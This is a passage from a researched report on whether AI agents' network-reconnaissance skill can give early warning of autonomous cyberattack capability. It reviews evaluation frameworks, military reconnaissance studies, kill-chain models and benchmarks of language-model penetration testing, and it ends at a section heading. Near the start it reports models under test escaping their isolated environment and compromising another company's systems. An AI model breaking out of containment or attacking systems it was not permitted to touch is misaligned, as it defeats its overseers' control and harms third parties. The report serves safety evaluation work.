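# Autonomous reconnaissance as an early warning sign of dangerous AI agents

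## What reconnaissance is, and what an early warning indicator must do

In computer security, reconnaissance means gathering information about a target system, such as which machines it contains, what software they run, who uses them and where they might be weak. Attackers do it, and so do the professional testers whom companies hire to attack their systems first. In recent years researchers have also had AI agents do it. An AI agent is a language model that can repeatedly run programs, read the results and choose its next step without a person directing each move. Reconnaissance usually comes at or near the start of a cyberattack, so an agent's skill at it might give early warning that the agent is on its way to carrying out attacks alone.

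Suppose a tester gives an agent access to a network it knows nothing about. An hour later the agent has produced an accurate map showing forty machines, the services each one runs, and two machines that look neglected. To carry out the rest of an attack, the agent would have to break into one of those machines, gain greater control over it, move on to others, and steal or destroy something of value. What can the tester infer from the map about the agent's ability to do this? The agent may be close to completing an attack, or mapping may be the easy part and the agent may fail to break into even one machine.

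*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), opens with a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. A developer would want to learn of such an ability before it leads to an incident like this one. An early warning indicator is a measurement that changes before a danger arrives, early enough for someone to act on it. The time between the change and the danger is the indicator's lead time.

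### The terms

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, defines reconnaissance as actively or passively gathering information that can support targeting. This may be information about the victim's organisation, infrastructure or staff. An attacker can use it to plan the first break-in, to decide what to go after once inside, or to direct more reconnaissance. MITRE puts attempts to figure out the victim's environment in a separate category, Discovery. The agent in the example already has access to the network, so strictly speaking it is doing Discovery. The two require much the same skill, and reconnaissance in the broad sense includes both.

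Reconnaissance also includes tasks of very different difficulty. *SoK* (2025), a study of how to measure security agents, has a rubric with five levels of reconnaissance. At the lowest level, an agent lists the target's basic assets. At the next three levels, it identifies the technologies and services on those assets, maps the points where someone could interact with the system, and explains what each point is for in the business. At the highest level, it ranks the likely, high-impact lines of attack. A claim that an agent "can do reconnaissance" is therefore unclear unless it includes the level the agent reached.

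The amount of help the agent gets also matters. In open-ended reconnaissance, the agent is told nothing about the system, including where a weakness might lie or whether one exists. Most security puzzles give the agent more help. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the solver exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", so the solver knows from the start that a weakness exists. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model on fifty such challenges and gave it an attacker's goal, details of the environment and instructions for using the tools. An intruder in an unfamiliar company network has none of this information and may spend days on a machine that has no weakness.

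A cyber range comes closer to the intruder's position. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, describes ranges as interactive simulations of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. Testers can run a multi-step attack there without harming anyone. They need a range or something similar to observe end-to-end offensive capability, the ability to carry out every stage of an attack without human help. A test for that ability is one kind of dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm.

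### Activity and skill

Reconnaissance is called an early warning sign in two senses, and evidence for one does not support the other. The older claim is that when somebody scans a network, an attack on that network may be coming. The newer claim is about skill, and holds that a model that is good at reconnaissance may be becoming dangerous. The two are easy to confuse because "precursor" is used for both. The IADC Lexicon's *Precursor* entry, taken from a US government glossary, defines the word as an observable sign that an attacker may be preparing to cause an incident. AI researchers use "precursor capability" to mean a lesser ability that a model must have, or usually gains, before it has the dangerous one.

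The claim about activity is easy to check, and it has not held up very well. In *An experimental evaluation to determine if port scans are precursors*, Panjwani, Tan and colleagues (2005) recorded 48 days of traffic to two target computers set up to monitor attackers. A port scan checks which of a computer's network entrances are open, and the security community often treated it as a sign that a break-in would follow. According to a summary from the researchers' university, the Clark School (2005) at Maryland, port scans came before only about 5% of attacks, and more than half of attacks followed no scan of any kind. The sample is old and small, with only two computers on one busy subnet. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reconnaissance must come first just because that would be sensible.

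More recent figures are more favorable. GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet scanning and sells the resulting intelligence, recorded 42 surges of scanning against makers of network equipment between December 2025 and March 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the maker later disclosed a vulnerability in 57% of these cases. The average lead was 12.1 days for scanning and 7.8 days for surges of password guessing, according to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures*. About half of all the surges preceded a disclosure within three weeks, which was 36% more than chance. If that figure is relative, chance alone would have matched roughly 37% of the surges with a disclosure, which would account for most of the apparent hits. GreyNoise's researchers present the pattern as a hypothesis to investigate, and it concerns disclosures of vulnerabilities,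 not attacks.

The studies of reconnaissance activity don't directly show whether reconnaissance skill is a warning sign. A model might be very good at reconnaissance and never touch a machine outside a laboratory, while a crude script can scan much of the internet without raising fears that more dangerous abilities will follow. The studies are useful here for their method. They compare the sign with what followed it, count the misses, and, in GreyNoise's case, check how often the sign would have appeared by chance.

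### Evaluations as early warning

The idea that tests of AI models could serve as an alarm took shape in May 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed dangerous capability evaluations, along with tests of whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. The paper had authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The phrase "early warning system" comes from the title of the accompanying post, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023).

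The 2023 paper describes two ways to get early warning. Before training a large new model, a developer can study weaker ones, either its own earlier models or experimental versions, and try to forecast the new model's abilities. Researchers can also use a test with tasks from very easy to very hard to track scores as they approach a possible danger threshold. Shevlane and colleagues recognised the main difficulty with forecasting from weaker models, which is that some abilities emerge only at greater scale, so the weaker models may give no sign of them. Their description of a model dangerous in cyber offence includes finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions after gaining access, and evading detection, but it does not single out reconnaissance.

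Phuong and colleagues followed in 2024 with *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Rodriguez and colleagues cite it as an example both of exercises in simulated networks and of studies that forecast a model's operational impact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at least one developer that has since added "early warning evaluations" with "alert thresholds" to its safety framework.

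Using reconnaissance as an early warning sign means monitoring a simpler skill to learn about a more dangerous one. Pistillo and Stix (2024), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argue for this approach in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They propose breaking each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", which they describe as "but for" skills because a certain action is impossible without them. Developers would report these simpler skills to government institutes as soon as internal tests revealed them, well before any model reached the final ability. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) goes further and recommends precursory capabilities as the standard metrics in company safety policies, replacing thresholds that differ from firm to firm.

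Pistillo and Stix explain the idea with a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs to know how to pick locks, which requires precision and good hand-eye coordination, and must first be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. All of these abilities are precursors to the burglary, but some are much better warnings than others. Hand-eye coordination is a poor warning because nearly everyone has it and hardly anyone robs vaults. Much of the dispute about reconnaissance is over whether it is more like hand-eye coordination or lock-picking. Listing the machines on a network looks more like coordination, while working out which of forty machines is worth attacking, and why, looks much more like lock-picking.

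### Four tests of an indicator

Economists have studied early warning indicators for longer than AI evaluators have. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed monitoring several quantities that tend to behave unusually before a currency collapses. When one of them passes a threshold, this signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months. The thresholds balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of missing many crises. A paper from the Bank for International Settlements, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), starts from the decision a policy maker has to make, and so adds requirements for the signal's timing and stability. Applied to AI models, these ideas yield three tests, and a fourth is needed because of the unusual way AI abilities rise together.

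To give early warning, skill at reconnaissance must reach its threshold in an earlier model than the first one that completes whole attacks. If both happen in the same model, the lead time is zero and the indicator only describes what that model can already do. The lead time must also be long enough for the developer to respond, for example by strengthening safeguards or postponing a release.

*The indicator must seldom miss.* A miss occurs when a model can complete attacks but its reconnaissance score never triggered a warning. Poor testing can cause a miss because, as CSIS points out, a model's performance varies substantially with its prompts, its tools, the time allowed and the user's expertise. This variation also makes the score less stable, since it may jump because the tester has better tools, even if the model hasn't changed.

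*It seldom gives false alarms.* A model that maps networks well but can do nothing further would cause a false alarm. An indicator that goes off for every such model costs money and causes delays, and people soon stop paying attention to it.

*It adds something to what general capability scores already show.* Shevlane and colleagues write that dangerous-capability results will often correlate with a model's overall capabilities. If reconnaissance rises in step with coding and reasoning, a developer could get the same warning from a coding benchmark it already runs. To check whether reconnaissance adds information, the developer can compare two models with equal general scores but different reconnaissance scores. If the model with the higher reconnaissance score gets no further into the attack, the developer has learned nothing new from that score.

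Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones, so moving the threshold alone cannot reduce both misses and false alarms. Economists can calibrate their thresholds on many past crises, but few AI models have been measured as they went from harmless to able to complete an attack. Any error rate that an evaluator quotes for a reconnaissance test will therefore rest on a handful of cases.

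### Necessary skills and the chain model

Pistillo and Stix's "but for" skills are necessary but not sufficient for a dangerous act. A reconnaissance test can therefore rule out models that fail it, without establishing that those that pass are dangerous. Suppose that eighteen of twenty models can map a small network, and three of those eighteen can also complete a whole attack. An alarm triggered by successful mapping would catch all three dangerous models, but fifteen of its eighteen alarms would be false. The test is useful while most models fail it, but it provides very little information once nearly all of them pass.

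Reconnaissance is more or less by definition necessary for end-to-end capability, which means doing every stage unaided. But a model can be dangerous without being good at reconnaissance. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply an ability the model lacks. For example, a criminal who already has the map needs only a model that can exploit it. CSIS similarly notes that a skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An agent that maps networks well does not meet that condition if mapping was never what held attackers back.

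A simple model puts numbers on this. An attack chain divides an attack into successive stages, and if the attacker must succeed at every one of them, the chance of completing the whole is the product of the chances at each:

P(whole attack) = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

The figures below are invented. They compare an earlier agent with a later one over four stages.

| Stage | Earlier agent | Later agent |
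|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Breaking in | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Gaining greater control | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Reaching the final goal | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Whole attack | about 1.4% | about 33% |

The later agent completes the attack about 23 times as often. Better reconnaissance accounts for a factor of 1.03, and the other three stages together account for the remaining factor of 22. Someone who tracked only the first row would have seen an excellent score improve slightly while the danger grew from minor to serious. Even with perfect reconnaissance, the earlier agent would have succeeded only 1.5% of the time. Its bottleneck, the stage that most limits whether the whole attack succeeds, was breaking in.

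By the same arithmetic, a low reconnaissance score puts an upper bound on how often an agent can complete an attack. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so an agent that maps only one network in fifty can complete at most one attack in fifty, however good it is at the other steps. Reconnaissance scores are therefore most informative about generations of agents that are bad at reconnaissance.

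Published risk models have this structure. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine of them, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and assumed in each that the attacker must succeed at every included step. They sometimes set the success rate of reconnaissance at 100%, because an attacker who failed at it would never have begun, and counted such failures as fewer attempted attacks. To save their experts' time, they also did not ask for new estimates of any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Both choices are sensible for estimating total harm, but they mean that a risk model of this type may have no variable for reconnaissance that an evaluator could watch.

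### Where the chain model fails

Multiplying the scores from separate stage tests wrongly assumes that the stages are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all networks are badly defended and an agent passes each of four stages there with probability 0.8, while in the well-defended half it passes each with probability 0.2. A tester who tries one stage at a time across all the networks will record 0.5 for every stage and predict a completed attack about 6% of the time. The true figure is about 21%, nearly all of it from the badly defended half. Murray and colleagues address this by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities is sound, provided the experts can judge them. An isolated test doesn't measure this conditional probability, so its score may be too low or too high.

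Agents can also retry after a failure. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Given ten tries at breaking in, the earlier agent, with its 0.10 chance per try, would succeed about 65% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 1.4% to about 9% with no gain in skill. This calculation probably overstates the agent's chances, since repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason and a noisy failure can alert the defenders. Still, an evaluator can learn little from a success rate without knowing how many attempts the agent was allowed.

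The most serious failure for this report is in how the chain measures reconnaissance. Each stage is either passed or failed, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores degrees of success, such as partial discovery of a network's structure. They count the quality of an attacker's reconnaissance in the success rates of the later steps. Both of the invented agents list the forty machines, so both pass the first stage nearly every time. If the later agent also picks out the one machine that nobody has maintained, its chance of breaking in might rise from 0.10 to 0.60 largely because it knows where to try, but the table would show the whole improvement as an improvement in breaking in.

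So a reconnaissance score could stay flat either because reconnaissance stopped mattering long ago and the progress came from elsewhere, or because reconnaissance drove the progress all along and the test was too coarse to detect it. To tell which, an evaluator would have to grade the judgement shown in the agent's map, or give the earlier agent the later agent's map in a cyber range and measure how much further it gets.

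## Before AI agents: reconnaissance in military doctrine and attack-chain models

Armies relied on reconnaissance long before people used the term in computer security. In the 1980s, the US Army sponsored a study of how closely good reconnaissance correlated with successful attacks. When the Army explains the purpose of reconnaissance in its manuals, it puts less emphasis on mapping and more on helping a commander decide than a newcomer might expect.

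The U.S. Army's *FM 34-2-1* (1991), a manual for intelligence officers in brigades and battalions, bases a reconnaissance plan on the questions the commander needs answered to accomplish the mission. The officer finds these questions by looking for gaps in what the unit knows, such as which route the enemy will take or where its anti-tank weapons are. The manual recommends pursuing only three or four questions at a time and keeping them narrow. Asking with what force a regiment will attack is too vague, so the officer should instead ask whether it will come in column with two battalions leading or with three battalions on line. Reconnaissance fails if the answer arrives too late for the commander to act on it, even if the answer is accurate.

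Reconnaissance continues after the fighting starts. According to the U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023), scouts fill gaps in the commander's knowledge before an operation. During the operation, they check which of several possible plans the enemy is following, which helps the commander judge whether their own plan is still valid. Afterwards, they stay in contact with the enemy to learn its next move. A report that an area is empty matters as much as a report of enemy activity.

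The less a commander already knows, the more the findings redirect the plan. The U.S. Army's *Reconnaissance and Security Operations* (2015) distinguishes reconnaissance "push" from reconnaissance "pull". In reconnaissance push, a commander who understands the situation fairly well sends scouts to particular places to test the assumptions behind a detailed plan. In reconnaissance pull, the commander knows little and has little time, so scouts search a broad area for weaknesses and pull the main force towards any they find. The commander gives up a well-rehearsed plan and needs several alternatives ready. Reconnaissance pull resembles the open-ended reconnaissance that an AI agent would do in an unfamiliar network. In both cases, the findings have little value until someone uses them to choose where to attack.

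### The RAND study

Goldsmith and Hodges (1987) tried to measure what reconnaissance contributes in a RAND Corporation study, *Applying the National Training Center Experience*. At the National Training Center in California, visiting army units fought mock battles against a skilled resident force that imitated a Soviet regiment. Both sides could react freely to each other, so reconnaissance could make a difference.

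The researchers read the training reports on 113 battles involving 17 visiting task forces and judged, for each, whether the attacker's reconnaissance had been good and whether the attack had succeeded. They counted reconnaissance as good if the scouts had found the defender's positions and obstacles and passed the information on, even if the commander then ignored it. To count as successful, an attacker generally had to take its objective and leave the defender ineffective while keeping enough strength to fight on. In 17 battles the quality of the reconnaissance was unclear. The results for the other 96 were as follows.

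| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Attacks | Succeeded | Failed | Standoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting units | Good | 13 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Visiting units | Poor | 50 | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Resident force | Good | 28 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| Resident force | Poor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The visiting units succeeded in 69% of their attacks after good reconnaissance and 8% after poor reconnaissance. For the resident force, the figures were 93% and zero. A defender who treated good reconnaissance by a visiting unit as a warning of a successful attack would have missed four of the thirteen successful attacks, and four of the thirteen warnings would have been false. That is a respectable record for an indicator, though it rests on few cases.

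Goldsmith and Hodges also collected a second set of data, which graded reconnaissance by how much of the job the scouts had done. Observers in the field filled in cards on 63 attacks by 14 task forces. They recorded whether the scouts had completed tasks such as pinpointing obstacles, setting up an observation post over the objective and reporting at least an hour before the main force set off. They also rated each attack from one to five, and no attack earned a five. Among deliberate attacks, the kind that allowed time for detailed reconnaissance, a rating of four went to:

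- 1 of the 18 attacks in which the scouts completed less than a fifth of their tasks;
- 5 of the 13 in which they completed between one and two fifths;
- 5 of the 9 in which they completed between two and three fifths.

Partial reconnaissance was therefore useful, and its usefulness increased as scouts did more of it. A test that recorded only whether the scouts had found the enemy would not have shown this.

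Goldsmith and Hodges concede that they cannot prove conclusively that the reconnaissance caused the victories, but they respond to two other explanations. The first is that good units may both scout well and fight well. They reply that most units had both successes and failures. The second is that a unit may have good days on which everything goes right. They reply that the resident force was generally consistent and still showed the link between reconnaissance and victory.

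Their second answer is weaker than it looks because they measured the resident force's reconnaissance indirectly. The training reports reviewed only the visitors' performance, so Goldsmith and Hodges had to infer how well the resident force's scouts had done from whether the visiting defenders had killed, captured or neutralised them. A battalion alert enough to destroy enemy scouts probably also fights well in the battle that follows. Differences in how well the visitors performed could therefore have produced much of the pattern, even if the resident force was consistent.

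The evidence from the visitors' own attacks has a similar problem. Among the rated deliberate attacks, 8 of the 13 with a timely reconnaissance plan earned a four, compared with only 3 of the 27 with a late one. But a staff that finishes its reconnaissance plan on time has probably finished its other plans on time too. Whoever judged the reconnaissance also judged the battle, and may have judged the scouting more harshly because they knew the attack had failed.

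Still, knowing where the enemy is probably makes some difference, and two consecutive attacks by the resident force suggest how it might. In one, the commander knew which places the scouts had not reached, planned accordingly and won. In the other, three observation posts had located every enemy company by the previous afternoon. The defenders then destroyed all eight scout vehicles sent to learn more, and changed their positions in several important ways before the attack, which essentially failed. Goldsmith and Hodges warn against drawing conclusions from isolated battles, but the failed attack fits the doctrine that reconnaissance must be continuous, because an excellent early map had gone out of date.

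Four years later, the U.S. Army was less cautious than RAND about causation. Its intelligence manual, *FM 34-2-1*, reproduced RAND's results as charts. The manual states that battles at the training centres "prove" good reconnaissance to be critical to successful attacks, and that a poor effort almost guarantees defeat. The data show only a strong association, on one training ground and against one opponent.

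### From kill chains to ATT&CK

The military also gave computer security the idea of an attack as a chain. US targeting doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find the target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon for it, engage it and assess the result. Planners call the sequence a kill chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole. The US Army has its own four-step process: decide, detect, deliver and assess. Under this process, the Army decides what to look for before it starts looking, and it repeats the steps as the operation unfolds.

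In 2011 Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the American defence company Lockheed Martin applied the idea to intrusions into computer networks. Their model, now known as the Cyber Kill Chain, has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets, for example by collecting names and email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker packages malicious code in a form the victim might open.
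3. Delivery: the package reaches the victim.
4. Exploitation: the code takes advantage of a weakness and runs.
5. Installation: the attacker gains a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the foothold makes contact with a server that the attacker runs.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, such as stealing data.

The first six stages give the attacker a foothold on only one machine. If the data are elsewhere, the attacker still has to explore the network, move to other machines and work out which ones matter. The model puts all of this in the seventh stage, so its reconnaissance stage covers only the information gathering done before the break-in.

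MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue classifies this later exploration as Discovery, separate from Reconnaissance. Discovery includes finding out which accounts exist and which other machines the attacker can reach. MITRE built the catalogue around attackers' behaviour inside networks, and added Reconnaissance to the main version only in 2020, long after Discovery.

The division matters for anyone who wants to use reconnaissance as a warning sign, because an attacker may have to explore again after every move. For the two invented agents of the chain model, improving reconnaissance from 0.95 to 0.98 multiplied the chance of success by only 1.03. If the attack instead needs one round of reconnaissance outside the network and five rounds of discovery inside it, all independent and equally difficult, the earlier agent gets through all six about 74% of the time and the later one about 89%, an increase by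 a factor of 1.2. The later rounds may well be harder, because the defenders may have noticed something and each new part of the network is unfamiliar. A score from the opening stage alone would then overstate how well the agent can explore throughout a whole attack.

### Criticism of linear chains

Critics commonly complain that Lockheed Martin's model suits only attacks in which an outsider sends malicious software to a victim. In a 2014 article for the security site Dark Reading, Giora Engel argued that it reinforces an old habit of guarding the perimeter and blocking malware, when defenders also need to find intruders who are already inside. A dishonest employee needs no delivery stage, and someone who has bought a working password may need no malicious software. Critics add that defenders can see little of the earliest stages, which mostly take place outside their network, even though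 the model is mainly meant to help them stop attacks early.

Supporters of the chain can reply that Hutchins and his colleagues wrote for defenders and had no need to describe every intrusion. They advised collecting evidence at each stage, since an attacker who changes one part of a method often reuses the others. In their example, Lockheed Martin faced three related intrusion attempts in March 2009. The last exploited a flaw unknown to both the software's maker and the defenders, but the defenders recognised the attempt because other details matched the earlier ones. The chain was useful there even though nobody had detected the reconnaissance.

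Paul Pols developed the Unified Kill Chain in 2017 with the security firm Fox-IT and Leiden University. It combines Lockheed Martin's stages with ATT&CK's categories into eighteen phases, including a separate phase for discovery inside the network. Attackers can skip or repeat phases in this model, and ATT&CK prescribes no order at all.

These revisions describe real intrusions better, but they weaken the case for early warning. If reconnaissance always came first, a defender who detected it would know that the rest of the attack was still to come. But if an attacker can explore at any point, the defender cannot tell from exploration alone how far the attack has progressed. Reconnaissance can still be important under the looser models, but its timing has to be established from evidence.

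### Does scanning come before attacks?

The 2005 experiment at the University of Maryland is the most direct test of the timing. Its 5% figure covers port scans alone, according to Network Computing's *Security Expert Finds Port Scans Not Tied To Hack Attacks* (2005). Attackers also ran vulnerability scans, which look for known weaknesses. Nearly three-quarters of the attacks that followed a scan came after both types. Since the Clark School reported that more than half of attacks had no prior scan, the combination can have preceded at most about 37% of all attacks. Scanning was therefore a better sign than the 5% figure suggests, especially when an attacker looked for weaknesses after finding open ports, but a defender who relied on it would have had no warning of most attacks.

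The study may have missed some links between scans and attacks because Panjwani and colleagues grouped them by pairs of source and destination addresses. A scan from one computer followed by an attack from another would count as an attack without warning. A reader commenting on security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Are Port Scans Precursors to Attack?* (2005) raised much the same objection, expecting little correlation between a scan and a final stealthy attack unless the attacker was stupid. Michel Cukier, one of the researchers, told Datamation that how the test network was set up might have influenced the results. If attackers did switch addresses, the share of attacks with no preceding scan was lower than the study reported, but the additional scans would still not help a defender who matches events by address.

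GreyNoise's 2025 report *Early Warning Signals* examined what followed surges of hostile activity against "edge" products, the firewalls, remote-access systems and similar devices that stand between a company's network and the internet. It found that, of 216 surges since September 2024, 80% were followed within six weeks by the disclosure of a new vulnerability in the same technology, and 50% within three weeks. The surges included password guessing and attempts to exploit older flaws as well as scanning, so some of the activity was already an attack.

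The pattern may be real, but the 80% figure means little without a comparison with chance. Large makers disclose vulnerabilities often. If a maker disclosed them at random, one every 26 days on average, 80% of randomly chosen dates would be followed by a disclosure within six weeks. GreyNoise searched more widely but saw the pattern in products from only eight makers, and a rate calculated for those makers will be higher than the rate for all the makers searched. GreyNoise also has a commercial interest, and its summary suggests that security chiefs use the trends as a credible reason to ask for more resources.

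GreyNoise's follow-up study, *Ten Days Before Zero* (April 2026), made that comparison and found the margin over chance given earlier. Over 103 days it tracked 18 makers of network equipment and detected 104 surges. GreyNoise reported that 68 of these preceded a disclosure by the same maker, so the other 36 (35%) were false alarms. The study put the median lead time at 11 days, while CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* gives nine. Lead times varied widely. Eight surges preceded the disclosure of one severe Cisco flaw, the earliest by 39 days, while a Fortinet case gave one day's warning.

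An increase in the number of sessions, meaning individual connections, was a warning sign of a vulnerability, but an increase only in the number of addresses taking part was not. CyberScoop quotes GreyNoise's advice not to expect a vulnerability from an increase in addresses alone. Both numbers measure reconnaissance in some sense, so a defender who watched only the number of addresses would have concluded that reconnaissance does not predict vulnerabilities.

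GreyNoise's two headline figures don't give a miss rate, because they start from surges and leave out every disclosure that came without one. The Maryland study started from attacks and looked back for scans, and the attacks with no preceding scan are the more sobering result.

GreyNoise's founder, Andrew Morris, told CyberScoop that large waves of scanning for a certain device nearly always mean that somebody already knows about a vulnerability in it. On this account, attackers find the weakness first and then scan to see how many targets have it, which reverses the order of the first steps in Lockheed Martin's chain. GreyNoise's 2025 summary also includes the possibility that probing leads to the discovery of a new flaw. If Morris is right about most cases, a surge can usually alert customers before the device's maker discloses the flaw, but only after at least one attacker is able to exploit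 it.

### From activity to skill

RAND's results come closest to what an AI evaluator needs, because they measure how well units scouted, not just whether they did. But every task force at the training centre arrived with tanks, artillery and trained crews, so good reconnaissance was associated with victory only among units that could already attack. An AI agent that maps a network well but cannot break into any of it is like a scout platoon with no battalion behind it, and RAND's tables contain no such case. The results support the view that reconnaissance is valuable to an attacker who has everything else, but they give no reason to expect that whoever learns to scout will soon learn the rest.

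The miss rate for port scans does not transfer to AI models either. An attacker who skips the scan may be able to do one, but may have bought the information or decided to try the same exploit on every address. So although more than half of the Maryland attacks came without a scan, it doesn't follow that half of all dangerous models would score badly on a reconnaissance test. GreyNoise's lead times also don't help developers, who need to know how many months or model generations separate good reconnaissance from complete attacks.

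The methods carry over better. An evaluator can take the models that complete attacks and check their earlier reconnaissance scores, as the Maryland researchers did with attacks and scans. An evaluator can also check whether models with high scores go on to complete attacks, similar to how GreyNoise tracked what followed surges. RAND could not refight a battle with the same troops and a worse map, but an evaluator can swap agents' maps in a cyber range, which could supply the causal evidence that Goldsmith and Hodges lacked.

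## 2023 and 2024: the first tests of AI agents as penetration testers

In 2023 and 2024, researchers began to measure how well language models could do penetration testing, in which companies commission attacks on their own systems. Several researchers scored the steps of an attack separately, so their results can show whether models that were good at finding things were also good at breaking in.

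The researchers tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and other models of the time, whose main weakness was using what they found. Newer models have overcome much of that weakness. In 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had worked from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser and built 8 working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) by itself. The early studies are still useful because an early warning indicator has to work on models that fail at most attacks, as these models did.

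### How the studies divided an attack

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines: seven easy, four medium and two hard. They split the known solutions into 182 sub-tasks. The models could not run programs, so certified penetration testers carried out the models' instructions and described the results to them. The testers had to follow even instructions that were clearly wrong, though they could correct for differences between versions of a tool.

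A year later, a team at Meta tested models without a human in the loop. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) let two sizes of Llama 3 run programs on one virtual machine to attack another, a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. Over 85 runs, they tested the models on four phases of a simulated ransomware attack: reconnaissance, identifying a vulnerability, exploiting it, and acting on the machine afterwards.

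*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) has 33 targets, 22 of them teaching exercises and 11 with real, publicly known flaws. Each target has milestones on the way to its flag, which show how far a failed attack got. GPT-4o attacked every target first alone and then with a person who gave it one sub-task at a time and could point out its mistakes.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four recent competitions. The models tried each task both unguided and with a series of questions that led towards the flag.

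| Study | Models | Targets | Human help | Information gathering | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard | 13 machines | Testers carried out every step | 9 of 12 port scans for each model | 1, 5 and 2 machines |
| Wan and colleagues | Llama 3 70B and 405B | 1 server, 85 runs | None | Found services efficiently | No successful exploit |
| Gioacchini and colleagues | GPT-4o | 33 systems | None, then a person setting sub-tasks | Alone, on real flaws: located 100%, identified the application on 55% | 21% alone, 64% with help |
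| Zhang and colleagues | Eight models | 40 tasks | None, then guiding questions | No separate score | 5% to 17.5% in both conditions |

### Finding services and understanding them

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, and each model completed 9 of the 12 port-scanning sub-tasks. However, GPT-4 completed the attack on five machines, Bard on two and GPT-3.5 on one. An evaluator who tracked only port scanning would have missed the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

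The models did differ in deeper reconnaissance. Deng's team counted four kinds of enumeration, which means listing what a website, network, file system or configuration contains. Of the 44 enumeration sub-tasks, GPT-3.5 completed 8, Bard 10 and GPT-4 22. The models ranked in the same order on whole machines.

But GPT-4, Bard and GPT-3.5 all did better on the sub-tasks closest to a break-in than on enumeration. These sub-tasks were using known exploits, injecting commands and gaining a remote command line. GPT-4 completed 15 of the 23 (65%), compared with half of the enumeration sub-tasks. The difference was slight for Bard and GPT-3.5. The numbers are small and cover only the ten most common types of sub-task, but they count against the idea that a model masters reconnaissance as a whole before moving on to later stages of an attack.

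Gioacchini and colleagues found a similar split within reconnaissance. Their percentages imply that, on the 11 targets with real flaws, GPT-4o working alone:

- located the target and its services on all 11;
- identified the vulnerable application on 6;
- picked the right known exploit for 5;
- configured the exploit correctly for 3;
- captured the flag on 1.

Five attacks ended because the agent could not identify the application, more than at any other step. It tended to accept its scanning tool's output without interacting with the target to learn what was running there. Its reconnaissance score could therefore be 100% or 55%, depending on whether the evaluator required it to identify services or applications. Even the 100% slightly overstates its ability, because four of the teaching exercises were mainly about discovering a service, and the agent failed the two that involved a less familiar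 protocol.

The gap was widest for Llama 3. Wan and colleagues report that it found services and open ports efficiently but could not use them to get in. It sometimes identified a vulnerability, but every attempt to exploit one failed. With no success in 85 runs, the true success rate was probably below about 3.5%, if the runs were independent. This limit applies only to the simple agent they built, and they acknowledge that someone who put more work into the prompts or the surrounding software might do better.

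Their scores for completed steps are harder to interpret. Some models spent more time on simple actions that were likely to succeed, such as network discovery, while others attempted difficult ones, such as moving to another machine. A model could therefore score well by favoring easy actions. Wan's team also used language models as graders, and found that one grader had given credit for successes that had not happened.

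Models also lost track of earlier results. This was the most common cause of failure in the unsuccessful trials that Deng and colleagues examined, occurring 74 times, compared with 34 for failure to write a valid exploit. The models also tended to keep working on whatever they had found last. They could start reconnaissance on the hard machines, but some services there only looked vulnerable, and the models completed none of these attacks.

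Deng's team then built a tool, PentestGPT, that kept a running tree of findings and remaining tasks. With it, GPT-4 completed eight machines instead of five. The underlying model was the same, so better use of its findings probably accounts for some of the gain, but the tool also changed how the model wrote its instructions and let the user correct the tree. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) objects that PentestGPT depended heavily on people. In one demonstration, its author worked out without the model's help that a firewall was making a tool fail. This criticism applies less to the original comparison of the three models, in which the testers were not supposed to contribute ideas.

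### The cost of finding a weakness

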